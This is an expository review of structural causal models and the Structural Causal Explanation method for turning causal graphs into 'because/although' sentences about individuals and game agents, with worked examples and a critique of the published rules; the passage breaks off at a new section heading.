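# Causal explanations of agent behaviour over time in interactive environments

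## What does it mean to explain an agent's behaviour causally?

A causal explanation of an agent's behaviour identifies the conditions that produced an action and leaves out those that only accompanied it. In computer science, an agent is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in them, such as a game-playing program, a robot or a self-driving car.

*Causal Explanations Over Time* (Rödling, Zečević and colleagues, 2025) tests its method on CoinRunner, a small video game in which a figure named Mario moves over a grid that holds a gold coin, a power-up, an enemy (the "Goomba") and a goal. Running into the enemy earns nine points if Mario has already picked up the power-up; otherwise the game ends with a score of −20. At one moment in a recorded game, Mario runs at the Goomba, and someone asks why.

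There are several ways to explain why Mario went for the enemy. One is that he had the power-up and the enemy was still on the board. Another is that the collision would bring nine points. A third is that he would have gone for the power-up first if it had still been on the board. All of these can be true of the same moment, but they need different evidence. The first depends on what came before the action, the second on what comes after it, and the third on what the agent would do in a situation that never arose.

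### Causes, purposes and alternatives

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, distinguish mechanistic, teleological and counterfactual explanations. These categories overlap, because a counterfactual can also give a purpose. Suppose a self-driving car stops for pedestrians. "If the pedestrians had not been crossing, the car would not have stopped" is a counterfactual about the cause of the stop, and it gives no purpose. "If the car had not stopped, it would have hit them" is about the effect of the stop, and so conveys that the car stopped to avoid hitting them.

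The nine points come after the run, so they cannot have caused it, which is a problem for explaining the run by its purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues reply that a teleological explanation is still implicitly causal: the car stopped because it had already computed that not stopping would turn out worse. This works for a car that plans, but it is much less clear for Mario. Rödling and colleagues programmed his behaviour as a fixed routine (fetch the power-up, then hit the enemy, then head for the goal), and such a program need not compute points at all. The points may explain why a programmer would choose that routine, but "to score nine points" would be only a plausible story about what happened inside the program. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the behaviour, and explanations that sound the most natural can easily be unfaithful.

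People find explanations that refer to purposes natural. Gyevnar and colleagues had 54 participants watch 14 short driving scenes and explain what a particular vehicle did, and 382 others rated the explanations. The raters judged teleological explanations significantly better than counterfactual ones, and how purposive an explanation seemed was the best predictor of its rated quality. This preference was the same whether they thought the driver was a human or a machine. Celar and Byrne had earlier found people more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with mechanistic ones, but their program only decided whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and few people would treat that as an agent with aims. These ratings measure how well an explanation satisfies a listener, not how accurately it describes what happened.

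*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) draws on the interventionist idea in philosophy that to explain something is to answer questions about what would have happened had things been different. On that view, Mario's power-up explains his run only because the run depended on it. The background colour would not explain the run, even if it had been the same every time he ran at an enemy. Distinguishing dependence from co-occurrence requires a representation of what depends on what, usually a structural causal model.

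### The structural causal model

A structural causal model (SCM), a formalism due to Judea Pearl, is a set of variables, each determined by an equation from its direct causes and an unmodelled influence. Formally, an SCM is a 4-tuple, M = ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates the four components with an example in which physicians at a clinic choose between two treatments, labelled 0 and 1, for patients with a chronic disease.

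- **U** holds the unmodelled variables, whose values come from outside the model. Here there is one, the patient's age, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- **V** holds the named variables: the treatment X and the recovery Y, where Y = 1 means that the patient recovers.
- **F** holds one equation for each named variable, of the general form vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the values of its direct causes. In the clinic, X ← 1 if U < 0.8, and 0 otherwise; Y ← 1 if U < 0.4 − ΔX, and 0 otherwise. The constant Δ lies between 0 and 0.4.
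- **P(U)** is the probability distribution over the unmodelled variables. Here every age between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

The equations use an arrow instead of an equals sign because the dependence runs one way. Age and treatment determine recovery, but curing a patient by other means would not change which treatment she had received. All the randomness in the model comes from U, so once a patient's age is given, the equations determine everything else.

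Every SCM has a causal graph, with a node for each named variable and an arrow from each direct cause (the parent) to its effect (the child). A variable's ancestors are its parents, their parents and so on, and its descendants are its children, their children and so on. The clinic's graph has a single arrow, from treatment to recovery. Because age appears in both equations but isn't a named variable, Bareinboim and colleagues add a dashed, double-headed line to mark a hidden common cause, or confounder. They also point out that a graph's real assumptions are in its missing arrows, since an arrow from A to B only means that A may influence B directly, while a missing arrow rules that out.

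The graph shows that the treatment influences recovery, but not whether it helps or harms. Replacing 0.4 − ΔX with 0.4 + ΔX in the recovery equation leaves the graph unchanged but makes the other treatment the better one. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to produce explanations, because the graph cannot distinguish "she recovered because of the treatment" from "she recovered in spite of it".

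The causal effect coefficient, written α, fills that gap. It is simplest in a linear model, where each equation is a weighted sum of the parents plus the unmodelled term:

Vⱼ ← Σᵢ αᵢ→ⱼ Vᵢ + Uⱼ

Raise the parent Vᵢ by one unit, hold the other parents and Uⱼ fixed, and Vⱼ changes by αᵢ→ⱼ. The sign of the coefficient gives the direction of the influence and its size gives the strength. In non-linear models nobody can simply read the number off the equation. For causes with only two values, Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Explanations of Structural Causal Models*, give the standard definition of an average causal effect, which is the average outcome when someone sets the cause to 1 minus the average outcome when someone sets it to 0. (This matches the coefficient in a two-variable linear model. In larger ones the average effect also includes whatever the cause does through intermediate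 variables, and the coefficient covers the direct arrow alone.)

### Observing, setting and imagining

Setting a cause to a value is different from the cause happening to have that value, and in the clinic example the difference can be large. Let Δ be 0.1, so that patients on treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4 and patients on treatment 1 recover if it is below 0.3.

To an outsider who reads only the clinic's records, treatment 1 looks far better than treatment 0. The physicians give treatment 0 to patients aged 0.8 and above, who are all too old to recover on it, so its recovery rate is zero. They give treatment 1 to everyone younger, and the patients below 0.3 recover, which is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, of those who receive it.

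Suppose the outsider now intervenes. An intervention, written do(X = 0), replaces the equation that normally determines X with the constant 0 and leaves every other equation unchanged. Everyone then gets treatment 0, regardless of age, and 40% recover, compared with 30% under do(X = 1). The average causal effect of moving from treatment 0 to treatment 1 is therefore −0.1, so treatment 0 is better. Treatment 1 looks better in the records because the physicians reserved treatment 0 for patients whom neither treatment could help. An explainer that inferred the sign of the effect from the records would cite treatment 1 as a reason for recoveries that it made less likely.

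A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. For example, if a patient received treatment 1 and did not recover, we can ask whether she would have recovered on treatment 0. Course slides by Assaad, Devijver and Gaussier give three steps for answering this kind of question. The first, abduction, is to infer the unmodelled variables from what was observed. The patient got treatment 1, so her age is below 0.8, and it failed, so her age is at least 0.3. The second, action, is to replace the treatment equation with X = 0. The third, prediction, is to run the altered model for a patient in that age range. She recovers if her age is between 0.3 and 0.4, which is a fifth of the range, so the probability is 20%.

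The recovery rate "on treatment 0" is therefore 0%, 40% or 20%, depending on whether we observe the treatment, set it, or imagine it changed for a patient whose outcome is already known. Sometimes the evidence fully determines the unmodelled variable, so the counterfactual answer is certain. In the slides, a dog-person is happy with a dog and unhappy without one, and the opposite is true of an anti-dog person. Somebody who has no dog and is unhappy must be a dog-person, and would have been happy with a dog.

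Writers on causality usually treat "why?" as a counterfactual question. Bareinboim and colleagues, for example, ask whether hard braking prevented an accident. Rödling and colleagues, however, say in a footnote that the "why" in their method is not directly tied to counterfactuals and only reflects how people phrase the question. Their method takes reasons from the model's arrows and coefficients, without the steps of abduction, action and prediction. How much this loses depends on the model. If Y ← αX + U, then changing X by d changes this individual's Y by αd whatever U is, so the coefficient already gives the counterfactual answer. Pearl, in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, uses simple linear examples of this sort to get closed-form solutions. The clinic example is not linear, and the 20% cannot be inferred from its coefficient of −0.1.

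### Agents and the feedback loop

Unlike the clinic patient, who is treated once, Mario acts repeatedly. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) describes the standard picture, in which the agent is in a state (a list of facts about the current situation) at each time step and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and, if the agent learns, returns a reward. If the agent sees only part of the state, what it sees is called an observation. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, and a stochastic policy gives each action a probability.

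A rollout is one recorded run of an agent in its environment. Rödling and colleagues store each rollout of their game as a sequence of frames and describe each frame mostly with yes-or-no variables, such as whether the enemy exists and whether the player is targeting it. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a stretch of interaction or a single action. The question about Mario is about a single action, though a good answer may have to refer to a stretch of the rollout.

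None of this requires a new formalism, because a policy can be one of the equations of an SCM. The physicians' rule for assigning treatments was already a policy in this sense. With Sₜ for the state at time t and Xₜ for the action, the agent and its environment come to two equations:

Xₜ ← π(Sₜ, Uₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ ← g(Sₜ, Xₜ, U′ₜ)

where π is the policy and g is whatever the environment does in response. Bareinboim and colleagues write out the case of a shop's inventory. Today's stock depends on yesterday's stock, on whether the manager ordered goods yesterday and on random disturbances; today's order depends on today's stock and on the manager's possible errors. So the state influences the action, and the action influences the next state. This is the feedback loop.

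If the loop is drawn with one node for the state and one for the action, it forms a cycle, and most causal methods require graphs without cycles. The standard remedy, which *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Embodied Systems* (Howard and Kunze, 2024) lists as the full-time graph, is to give every variable a separate copy for each time step. The cycle then unrolls into a chain, S₁ → X₁ → S₂ → X₂ and so on, with direct arrows from each state to the next as well. We can use this graph to answer "why?" in three ways. We can trace the arrows back from an action to its causes, or forward to its consequences, which must include any purpose it has. We can also change something and run the equations again from that point, which gives a counterfactual answer.

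The loop also complicates the example's first answer, that Mario ran at the Goomba because he had the power-up. He had the power-up because he had fetched it some frames earlier, so his own action helped create the situation that explains his later one. An explanation confined to the current frame would take the power-up as given. A longer explanation would include his earlier choice to fetch it, but that choice had causes too, so the explanation has to stop somewhere. Counterfactuals also get harder because Mario's actions affect what he faces later. If he had not fetched the power-up, the later frames of the recording would no longer show the situations he would have faced.

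The sentence-generating methods discussed here come from one line of work by Matej Zečević, Devendra Singh Dhami, Kristian Kersting and co-authors. In 2021, Zečević and colleagues introduced Structural Causal Explanation (SCE), which turns a static causal graph into an answer about one individual; they revised the paper in 2022. In June 2025, Rödling and colleagues extended SCE to time series and agents, as temporal SCE (T-SCE). In April 2026, Zečević, Dhami and Kersting restated the static and temporal versions as a single theory in *Causal Articulation Theory (CAT)*, which they offer as an alternative to the explanations that language models produce.

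## How is a sentence generated from a structural causal model?

SCE takes a table of data about a population, a causal graph with a coefficient on each arrow, and a why-question about one individual. It traces the arrows back from the variable the question is about. For each cause it reaches, it selects "because" or "although" by comparing the individual with the population average. The words come from a fixed scheme, so the same inputs always produce the same sentence.

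Zečević and colleagues develop the method using an invented patient, Hans, named after Clever Hans, a horse that people wrongly believed could do arithmetic. In machine learning, the horse's name is now used for models that reach right answers for wrong reasons. A doctor notices that Hans's mobility is poor and asks a model trained on patients' records why. If the answer conflicts with the doctor's causal beliefs, he tells the model's developer, who corrects it. This works only if the doctor can identify the model's causal assumptions from the sentence it generates.

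Each record holds four numbers. Hans's age is 93.8, his nutrition 58.8, his health 2.6 and his mobility 26.2, and for the last three a higher number is better. The average mobility is 35.6. The authors print no averages for the other variables, but they describe Hans as old, well nourished and in below-average health. The causal graph has four arrows:

- age → nutrition, with a positive coefficient (older patients eat better);
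- age → health, with a negative coefficient (ageing harms health);
- nutrition → health, with a positive coefficient;
- health → mobility, with a positive coefficient.

They give no numerical values for these coefficients, saying only that age has a larger effect on health than nutrition does, in absolute value.

### The why-question

A why-question in SCE is a comparison that has to be true. Write x for the individual's value of a variable X, μˣ for the population mean, and R for one of the two relations "less than" and "greater than". The question is then

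Q_X := R(x, μˣ)

and it is valid only if the comparison holds. "Why is Hans's mobility bad?" becomes 26.2 < 35.6, which is true, so the algorithm can go ahead. "Why is Hans's mobility good?" becomes 26.2 > 35.6, which is false, so there is nothing to explain. A patient whose mobility was exactly average would give rise to no valid question at all.

"Bad" therefore means only "below average", which is narrower than what people usually want to know when they ask why. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which also uses structural causal models, formalises questions of the form "Why P rather than Q?", where Q is a hypothetical alternative. A doctor might ask why Hans cannot climb stairs when he could last year, or why he is less mobile than other men of 93. SCE compares him only with the average member of the population the data describe. Rödling and colleagues later relaxed this slightly by allowing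 other population statistics, such as the tenth percentile, in place of the mean.

### "Because" and "although"

For each arrow X → Y that it reaches, the algorithm collects five numbers, which Zečević and colleagues call a causal scenario:

C_XY := (α_X→Y, x, y, μˣ, μʸ)

The choice of conjunction depends on the coefficient on the arrow, the individual's values for the cause and the effect, and the population mean of each. Only three signs matter: whether the coefficient is positive or negative, whether the cause is above or below its mean, and whether the effect is above or below its mean. The intended test multiplies the sign of the coefficient by the sign for the cause (+ for above the mean, − for below). If the product matches the sign for the effect, the cause gets "because". Otherwise it gets "although".

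Hans's health is below average, and the coefficient from health to mobility is positive, so his health lowers his mobility. His mobility is low, so the sentence introduces health with "because". His age is above average and its coefficient is negative, so age lowers his health and is also introduced with "because". His nutrition is above average and its coefficient is positive, so nutrition raises his health. His health is still poor, so the sentence introduces nutrition with "although".

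Zečević and colleagues argue for this informally, by considering whether an observed pair of values is "surprising" given the coefficient. In a linear model there is a firmer justification. The population mean of Y is then the weighted sum of the parents' means plus the mean of U, written ū here. Subtract this from the individual's own equation and

y − μʸ = Σᵢ αᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) + (u − ū)

The left side is the gap between this individual and the average, which is what the why-question is about. Each term αᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) is one parent's contribution to the gap. A parent gets "because" when its contribution has the same sign as the gap, and "although" when it has the opposite sign. For a linear model, the choice between the two words can therefore be checked by arithmetic.

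The equation also contains an unmodelled term, U, which the basic method never reports. Every parent may contribute in the opposite direction to the gap, leaving U to account for all of it. SCE would then produce "although" clauses and no "because".

### A slip in the printed rules

The paper states the test as two explanation rules in first-order logic. ER1, called "excitation", yields "because", and ER2, called "inhibition", yields "although". (The authors borrowed the names from the way neurons act on one another.) R₁ and R₂ are opposite inequalities, and s(α) is the sign of the coefficient:

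ER1: R₁(s(α), 0) ∧ (R₂(y, μʸ) ∨ R₁(x, μˣ))

ER2: R₁(s(α), 0) ∧ R₁(y, μʸ) ∧ R₂(x, μˣ)

With Hans's values, the printed rules produce the reverse of the published explanation, namely that Hans is unhealthy because he eats well, although he is 93. The coefficient for age is negative, so R₁ must be "less than" and R₂ "greater than". ER1 then requires health above average or age below average, and neither is true of Hans. ER2 requires health below average and age above average, and both are true, so age gets "although". The coefficient for nutrition is positive, so R₁ is "greater than" and R₂ "less than". ER1 then requires health below average or nutrition above average, and both are true, so nutrition gets "because".

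The paper's proof that the two rules exclude each other confirms this reading. In the proof, 0 stands for "less than" and 1 for "greater than", and the signs are listed in the order coefficient, effect, cause. Age is then 001, which the proof places under ER2, and nutrition is 101, which it places under ER1.

Here are all eight combinations, with the word that the intended test gives and the word that the printed rules give.

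| Coefficient | Cause | Effect | Example | Intended | As printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | above | above | good health, good mobility | because | because |
| + | below | below | bad health, bad mobility (Hans) | because | because |
| + | above | below | good nutrition, bad health (Hans) | although | because |
| + | below | above | bad nutrition, good health | although | although |
| − | above | below | high age, bad health (Hans) | because | although |
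| − | below | above | low age, good health | because | because |
| − | above | above | high age, good health | although | because |
| − | below | below | low age, bad health | although | because |

The printed rules fail in four of the eight cases, three of which have a negative coefficient. The published sentences follow the intended test, so the code that generated them presumably does not follow the printed formula. But anyone who implemented SCE from the definition alone would get wrong sentences.

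The slip probably arose when an earlier formula was revised. *XAI Establishes a Common Ground Between Machine Learning and Causality* (Zečević, Dhami and colleagues, 2021) presents what looks like an earlier version of the same work, under the name Structural Causal Interpretation. There the arrow runs from Y to X, so y is the cause and x the effect, and the rest of the formula is the same. Read that way, with ageing harmful and good nutrition beneficial, the rules give the right words for Hans. (That version also prints the signs of these two coefficients the wrong way round.) When Zečević and colleagues reversed the arrow to run from X to Y, they seem to have left the other letters where they were. The older formula also fails for young patients. It gives "although" for a young patient in good health and "because" for one in bad health, as if youth were harmful.

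The 2025 version fixes all of these problems. Rödling and colleagues define one condition for when the cause and effect lie on opposite sides of their reference values, and another for when they lie on the same side. "Because" applies when the coefficient is negative and the sides are opposite, or when it is positive and the sides are the same. "Although" applies in the other two situations. These rules agree with the intended test in all eight cases, and everything below uses them.

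### "Mostly"

When a variable has more than one parent, a third explanation rule, ER3 or "preference", picks out the parent whose coefficient has the largest absolute value and adds the word "mostly" to that parent's clause. The parents of Hans's health are age and nutrition, and age is assumed to have the larger coefficient, so his poor health is "mostly" due to his age.

ER3 compares only the sizes of the coefficients α and ignores the patient's own values. In the linear equation above, a parent's contribution to the gap is α(x − μ), the coefficient multiplied by how far the patient's value is from the mean. ER3 therefore does not establish that age accounts for the greater part of this man's poor health, which is what "mostly due to his age" suggests in ordinary English.

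Some numbers help here. Rödling and colleagues generated synthetic data for the same four variables, and before adding noise and a carry-over from the previous year they set

nutrition = 0.5 × age

health = −0.2 × age + 0.6 × nutrition

Suppose a patient is 40 years older than average and scores 5 points below average on nutrition. Age takes 8 points off his health and nutrition takes off 3, but nutrition has the larger coefficient, so ER3 would attach "mostly" to nutrition. If age is measured in decades instead, its coefficient becomes −2 and "mostly" moves to age, even though only the unit has changed. The rule is therefore meaningful only if all the variables are on a comparable scale.

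"Mostly" can also be attached to a cause that works against the outcome, because ER3 ignores signs. The wording scheme prescribes "mostly" followed by either the "because" or the "although" phrase. In a model where age has the largest coefficient, a young patient in poor health would be unhealthy "mostly although he is young", which is not idiomatic English. The adverb is awkward to place even in ordinary cases. The paper's reference answer about a patient who failed to recover, because of his earlier condition and despite treatment, begins by stating that he "did mostly not recover", which a reader would take to mean that he recovered slightly.

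### The recursion

The explanation rules deal with one arrow. To explain the causes of causes, SCE applies itself to each parent in turn. With M for the model, D for the data and Pa(X) for the parents of X, the definition is

E(Q_X, M, D) = ( ⊕ ER(Z → X), ⊕ E(Q_Z, M, D) ), for every Z in Pa(X)

The symbol ⊕ joins results into a list, so the explanation of X consists of two lists, one of the rule results for every arrow into X and one of the explanations of X's parents. If X is a root, meaning it has no parents, the function returns the empty result ∅.

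Each arrow gets a triple of codes, one each for ER1, ER2 and ER3. A 0 means the rule does not apply. For ER1 and ER2, −1 means the rule applies and the cause is below its mean, and 1 means the rule applies and the cause is above its mean. For ER3, 1 marks the parent with the largest coefficient. The calls for Hans are as follows.

1. **E(mobility).** The only parent is health. Health is low, mobility is low and the coefficient is positive, so the result is (−1, 0, 0). There is no competing parent, so ER3 stays at 0. The function now calls itself on health.
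2. **E(health).** The parents are age and nutrition. Age is high with a negative coefficient and is the stronger of the two, which gives (1, 0, 1). Nutrition is high with a positive coefficient, which gives (0, 1, 0). The function calls itself on both.
3. **E(age).** Age has no parents, so the result is ∅.
4. **E(nutrition).** The result is again ∅.

Put together, the output is a nested list:

( (−1, 0, 0), ( ((1, 0, 1), ∅), ((0, 1, 0), ∅) ) )

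The fourth call doesn't follow from the definition. Nutrition is not a root, because an arrow runs into it from age. Applied literally, the recursion would check that arrow, find high age, high nutrition and a positive coefficient, and add that Hans's nutrition is good because he is old. Zečević and colleagues prevent this with a further property, described in an appendix, that explanations do not repeat causes. Age has already served as a reason for Hans's health, so it doesn't appear again as a reason for his nutrition. They consider the relation between the two parents irrelevant to the question.

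The suppression keeps the sentence short but can remove important information. In the graph, age harms health directly but also improves it through nutrition, because older patients eat better. With the coefficients from Rödling and colleagues, the direct effect of one extra year is −0.2 and the effect through nutrition is 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.3, so an extra year raises health by 0.1 overall. In that model, Hans would be slightly less healthy if he were younger. SCE would still report that his health is bad because of his high age, since it uses only the direct arrow.

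The arithmetic is correct. Given how well Hans actually eats, his age does contribute negatively to the gap between him and the average. But a doctor who read the sentence as "he would be healthier if he were younger" would be wrong. The earlier point that a linear coefficient gives the counterfactual answer holds when one parent changes and the others stay fixed, but nutrition changes with age.

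The non-repetition property has one example and no formal definition, so its effect on other graphs is partly a matter of interpretation. Suppose the graph also had an arrow straight from age to mobility. Age would then appear in the first step, as a direct reason for Hans's poor mobility. On a plain reading, it could not appear again as a reason for his poor health, so the algorithm could report only that his health is poor although he eats well. Adding an arrow for a real causal effect would therefore remove the main reason from that part of the explanation.

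What counts as a repetition also depends on the question. If someone asks directly why Hans's nutrition is good, age has not yet appeared in the explanation, and the answer Zečević and colleagues expect is that he is older. If someone asks why Hans is old, the recursion stops at once because age is a root, and the output is "No causal explanation for Hans being old." Zečević and colleagues value this kind of answer because a model should be able to indicate that it contains no causes for something. The answer establishes only that the graph has no arrow into that variable, which may still have causes the graph leaves out.

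### From code to sentence

The last step turns the nested codes into words. ER1 becomes "because of X being low" (or "high"), ER2 becomes "although X is low" (or "high"), and ER3 puts "mostly" in front of whichever of these applies. The nesting of the list determines the nesting of the clauses, with "which is" introducing the reasons for a reason. For Hans the pieces are:

| Result | Words |
|---|---|
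| the question: mobility below average | "Hans's Mobility is bad" |
| health → mobility: (−1, 0, 0) | "because of his bad Health" |
| age → health: (1, 0, 1) | "which is mostly due to his high Age" |
| nutrition → health: (0, 1, 0) | "although his Food Habits are good" |

The right-hand column, read from top to bottom, is the published explanation. "Due to" means the same as "because of", and "food habits" is another name for nutrition.

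The codes contain only "below average" and "above average", so somebody has to specify, for every variable, which adjective, such as "bad", "high" or "good", goes with which side of the mean. Zečević and colleagues point out that the choice depends on the subject: a mountain is cold because of its "high" altitude, but a car is short of fuel because of a "bad" driving style, not a "low" one. Some of these adjectives add a judgement that the data do not support. In a population of professional dancers, someone with below-average mobility may still move extremely well, but SCE would label his mobility "bad".

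The paper states that the codes uniquely identify the sentence. Each set of codes does lead to only one wording, but many different patients share the same sentence. For example, Hans's health score of 2.6 and a score just under the average both produce "bad health". The sentence also loses some structure that the codes preserve. In the list, good nutrition is attached to health, but a reader of the sentence could also take the final "although" clause to qualify the whole statement about mobility. This ambiguity does little harm with four variables.

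*XAI Establishes a Common Ground* gives a smaller example with a population of three members, so readers can check every comparison by hand. The paper prints the values and the mean mobility, and readers can calculate the remaining means from the values.

| | Age | Nutrition | Health | Mobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hans | 80 | 75 | 35 | 25 |
| Jonas | 20 | 90 | 95 | 90 |
| Kurt | 24 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
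| Mean | 41.3 | 68.3 | 60 | 51.7 |

This Hans is older, better nourished, less healthy and less mobile than average, so the same graph produces the same sentence as before. Jonas is more mobile than average because he is healthy, and he is healthy because he is young and eats well. Kurt has poor mobility because he is unhealthy, and he is unhealthy because he eats poorly, although he is young.

Removing Kurt from the data raises the mean for nutrition to 82.5, which puts Hans's score of 75 below it. His other three comparisons stay the same. His nutrition now counts as "bad", and its clause changes from "although" to "because", so the explanation gives his diet as a reason for his poor health. Only the comparison group has changed, not Hans or the causal model. The new sentence isn't false, because Hans does eat worse than Jonas, but a doctor who saw it without knowing the comparison group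 might well advise him to change his diet.

### What the proofs establish

Zečević and colleagues prove three things about the method and describe all of the proofs as easy. They first prove that ER1 and ER2 never both apply to the same arrow. A causal scenario has three relevant signs, so there are 2³ = 8 cases. The proof lists six of them under ER1 and two under ER2, and no case appears in both lists. Together the lists cover all eight, so every arrow that the algorithm checks gets exactly one of the two words. (Values exactly equal to the mean fall outside the proof, which allows only "less than" and "greater than".)

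This guarantees that the output never gives one cause as a reason both for and against the same effect, but not that the chosen word is right. The proof is about the printed rules, and it is valid even though they pick the wrong word in four of the eight cases. It would hold for any other rules that assign each of the eight cases to one of two words, including the corrected rules, which assign four cases to each word.

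The termination proof assumes that the graph is finite and acyclic. Each call moves from a variable to one of its parents, so a path in an acyclic graph can never return to a variable it has already passed. Because there are finitely many variables, every path ends at a root. Rödling and colleagues remark that SCE could also run on graphs with cycles, provided that the wording step filters out cases in which a variable ends up explaining itself. The termination proof does not cover such graphs, so the recursion would need another stopping rule. Even in an acyclic graph, termination does not show that an explanation should stop at the roots, which are only the variables for which the modeller included no causes.

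The theorem with the widest scope states that SCE can use the output of any algorithm that learns a causal graph from data. The paper emphasizes this result, extending it to every learner "that will ever be invented". The proof is short because SCE needs only a number for each pair of variables from the model, and graph-learning algorithms return a matrix of such numbers. If the matrix contains only ones and zeros, for "arrow" and "no arrow", the paper notes that ER3 cannot be applied, because all causes then count as equally strong.

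Besides "mostly", such a matrix loses the sign of each coefficient, which Rödling and colleagues call its most important aspect. Because the matrix has no negative entries, the rules would treat every cause as beneficial. Hans's high age would then appear to improve his health, and the explanation would be that his health is bad although he is old and although he eats well, with no "because". The theorem is true in the sense that the algorithm will run on an unsigned graph and return an output, but it would also do so on random numbers that formed an acyclic graph.

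So the theorem is about what SCE can compute. The method assumes that the arrows and signs are correct, and if they aren't, the resulting sentence may be wrong about the patient. Zečević and colleagues also leave open whether three explanation rules are enough, and list a proof of completeness as future work.

One of their own examples shows how much depends on the signs. It uses well-known data comparing two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, which removes the stone through a small puncture. Overall, 78% of patients recovered after open surgery and 83% after the puncture procedure. Among patients with small stones, though, the rates were 93% for open surgery and 87% for the puncture procedure, and among those with large stones they were 73% and 69%. Open surgery did better in both groups and looks worse overall only because of stone size, which plays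 the same role as age in the clinic example.

Another example in the paper is a patient with a large stone who had the puncture procedure and did not recover. The generated explanation is that he failed to recover because of the large stone, although he had the puncture procedure. But when stone size is held fixed, the puncture lowers the recovery rate, by 6 points for small stones and 4 for large ones, so its coefficient is negative. Since the patient had the procedure (above average) and did not recover (below average), the correct word is "because". The test gives "although" if the coefficient is positive, as the misleading overall figures suggest. The graph for this example includes stone size and draws the arrows correctly, yet the sentence implies that the inferior treatment favoured recovery.

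They also consider the case where nobody recorded stone size. The graph then has a single arrow, from treatment to recovery, and the explanation becomes that the patient did not recover although he had the procedure. They suggest an extension that would add "because of an unknown reason". The linear equation given earlier shows when that addition is justified. If every named cause pushes against the outcome, the unmodelled term must account for more than the whole gap, so an unknown reason must exist. If at least one named cause gets "because", the unmodelled term may have pushed in either direction, and the signs alone do not determine which.

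## How far can the static explanations be trusted?

Zečević and colleagues tested SCE in four small experiments. They compared it with an older explanation method, applied it to graphs that algorithms had learned from data, used its output to train one of those algorithms, and surveyed 22 people about everyday causes. No one except the researchers read the generated sentences and judged whether they were true or helpful, so the evidence of their quality is mostly indirect.

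### Comparison with importance scores

Many explanation methods in machine learning, including CXPlain, return a score for each input instead of a sentence. Schwab and Karlen published CXPlain in 2019 as a causal method. It removes one input at a time from a predictive model, measures how much the prediction error increases, and trains a second model to estimate this increase in error. Zečević and colleagues applied it to Hans's poor mobility, using the same true SCM that SCE received. They trained ten CXPlain models on different random resamples of the data (bootstrapping), which gives a spread of scores for each input.

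CXPlain rated all three inputs as relevant, with age highest, nutrition second and health lowest. Unlike the SCE sentence, these scores don't show that age and nutrition affect mobility through health, its only direct cause in the graph, or, because they have no sign, that age harms Hans and nutrition helps him. Both methods gave age a stronger effect than nutrition.

The low score for health is odd because, in this graph, age and nutrition add nothing to a prediction of mobility once a patient's health is known, so a good predictor should rely on health. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a chain of the same shape, where the cause at the start had a large effect on the outcome but little importance for a predictor that was also given the intermediate variable. CXPlain's ranking is the reverse, which may mean that the predictor or the CXPlain models were poorly trained.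 Zečević and colleagues don't report how accurate the predictor was.

They make two further complaints about CXPlain, and neither is convincing. The first is that it always gives identical records the same scores, even though two patients with the same record may differ in their unmodelled influences. But SCE also gives identical records the same sentence. The second is that the ranking changes between patients generated by the same SCM. For one patient similar to Hans, age and nutrition swapped places, and for another, neither mattered much. An explanation of an individual case should be able to vary in this way, because a patient of average age cannot owe much of his poor health to his age. SCE's real advantages here are that it gives the signs of effects and distinguishes direct from indirect causes, which CXPlain does not. It can do both because its input is a signed graph.

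### Sentences from learned graphs

In practice somebody has to supply that graph. Zečević and colleagues examined the sentences produced when an algorithm learns it from data, using three graph learners. NOTEARS treats the search for an acyclic graph as a smooth optimisation problem, CGNN uses neural networks to try out candidate graphs, and DAG-GNN combines a neural network with a constraint that rules out cycles. The four data sets covered altitude and temperature, the health of patients like Hans, the remaining mileage of a car, and recovery after treatment for kidney stones. For nine why-questions, they print the sentence from each learned graph beside a reference sentence from the true graph.

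Only 11 of the 27 sentences match the reference exactly. More than half of those are correct statements that the graph contains no cause.

| Learner | Correct, of 6 questions with a cause | Correct, of 3 questions with no cause |
|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | 2 | 3 |
| CGNN | 2 | 2 |
| DAG-GNN | 1 | 1 |

NOTEARS would get one more right if we ignored a superfluous "mostly". A learner that always returned an empty graph would get three of the nine right, which is more than DAG-GNN did.

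None of the learners produced a correct explanation of Hans's mobility. DAG-GNN found no cause. CGNN's graph gave the explanation that his mobility is bad "because of his good nutrition". NOTEARS produced the example the paper discusses most, that Hans's mobility is bad, in spite of his high age, mostly because of his bad health, which is mostly due to his good food habits. Zečević and colleagues attribute this to two errors in the graph. NOTEARS added an arrow from age to mobility and gave the arrow from nutrition to health a negative sign. The words "in spite of" also imply that the new arrow is positive, so that mobility increases with age. High age no longer appears as a reason for bad health, as expected under the rule against repeating causes once age has its own arrow to mobility.

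The researchers attribute the errors to NOTEARS assuming linear relationships, when they had generated the patient data from a non-linear model. They also didn't tune the learners' settings, so the table is a poor guide to how well the three algorithms can perform. More fundamentally, some of the errors arise because a linear model with Gaussian noise (noise that follows the bell curve) fits the data equally well whether altitude causes temperature or temperature causes altitude. DAG-GNN could arrive at either direction depending on its random starting point, and the printed run led to the explanation that the Matterhorn is high because it is cold.

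Zečević and colleagues regard the absurd sentences as a success for SCE because a reader can see at once that something is wrong with the learned graph. This is reasonable as long as the reader already knows roughly what the answer should be, as with a sentence claiming that cold weather raises mountains. But a doctor investigating an unfamiliar disease would get a sentence in the same form, with nothing in it to indicate whether the graph's arrows were right.

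### Explanations as training data

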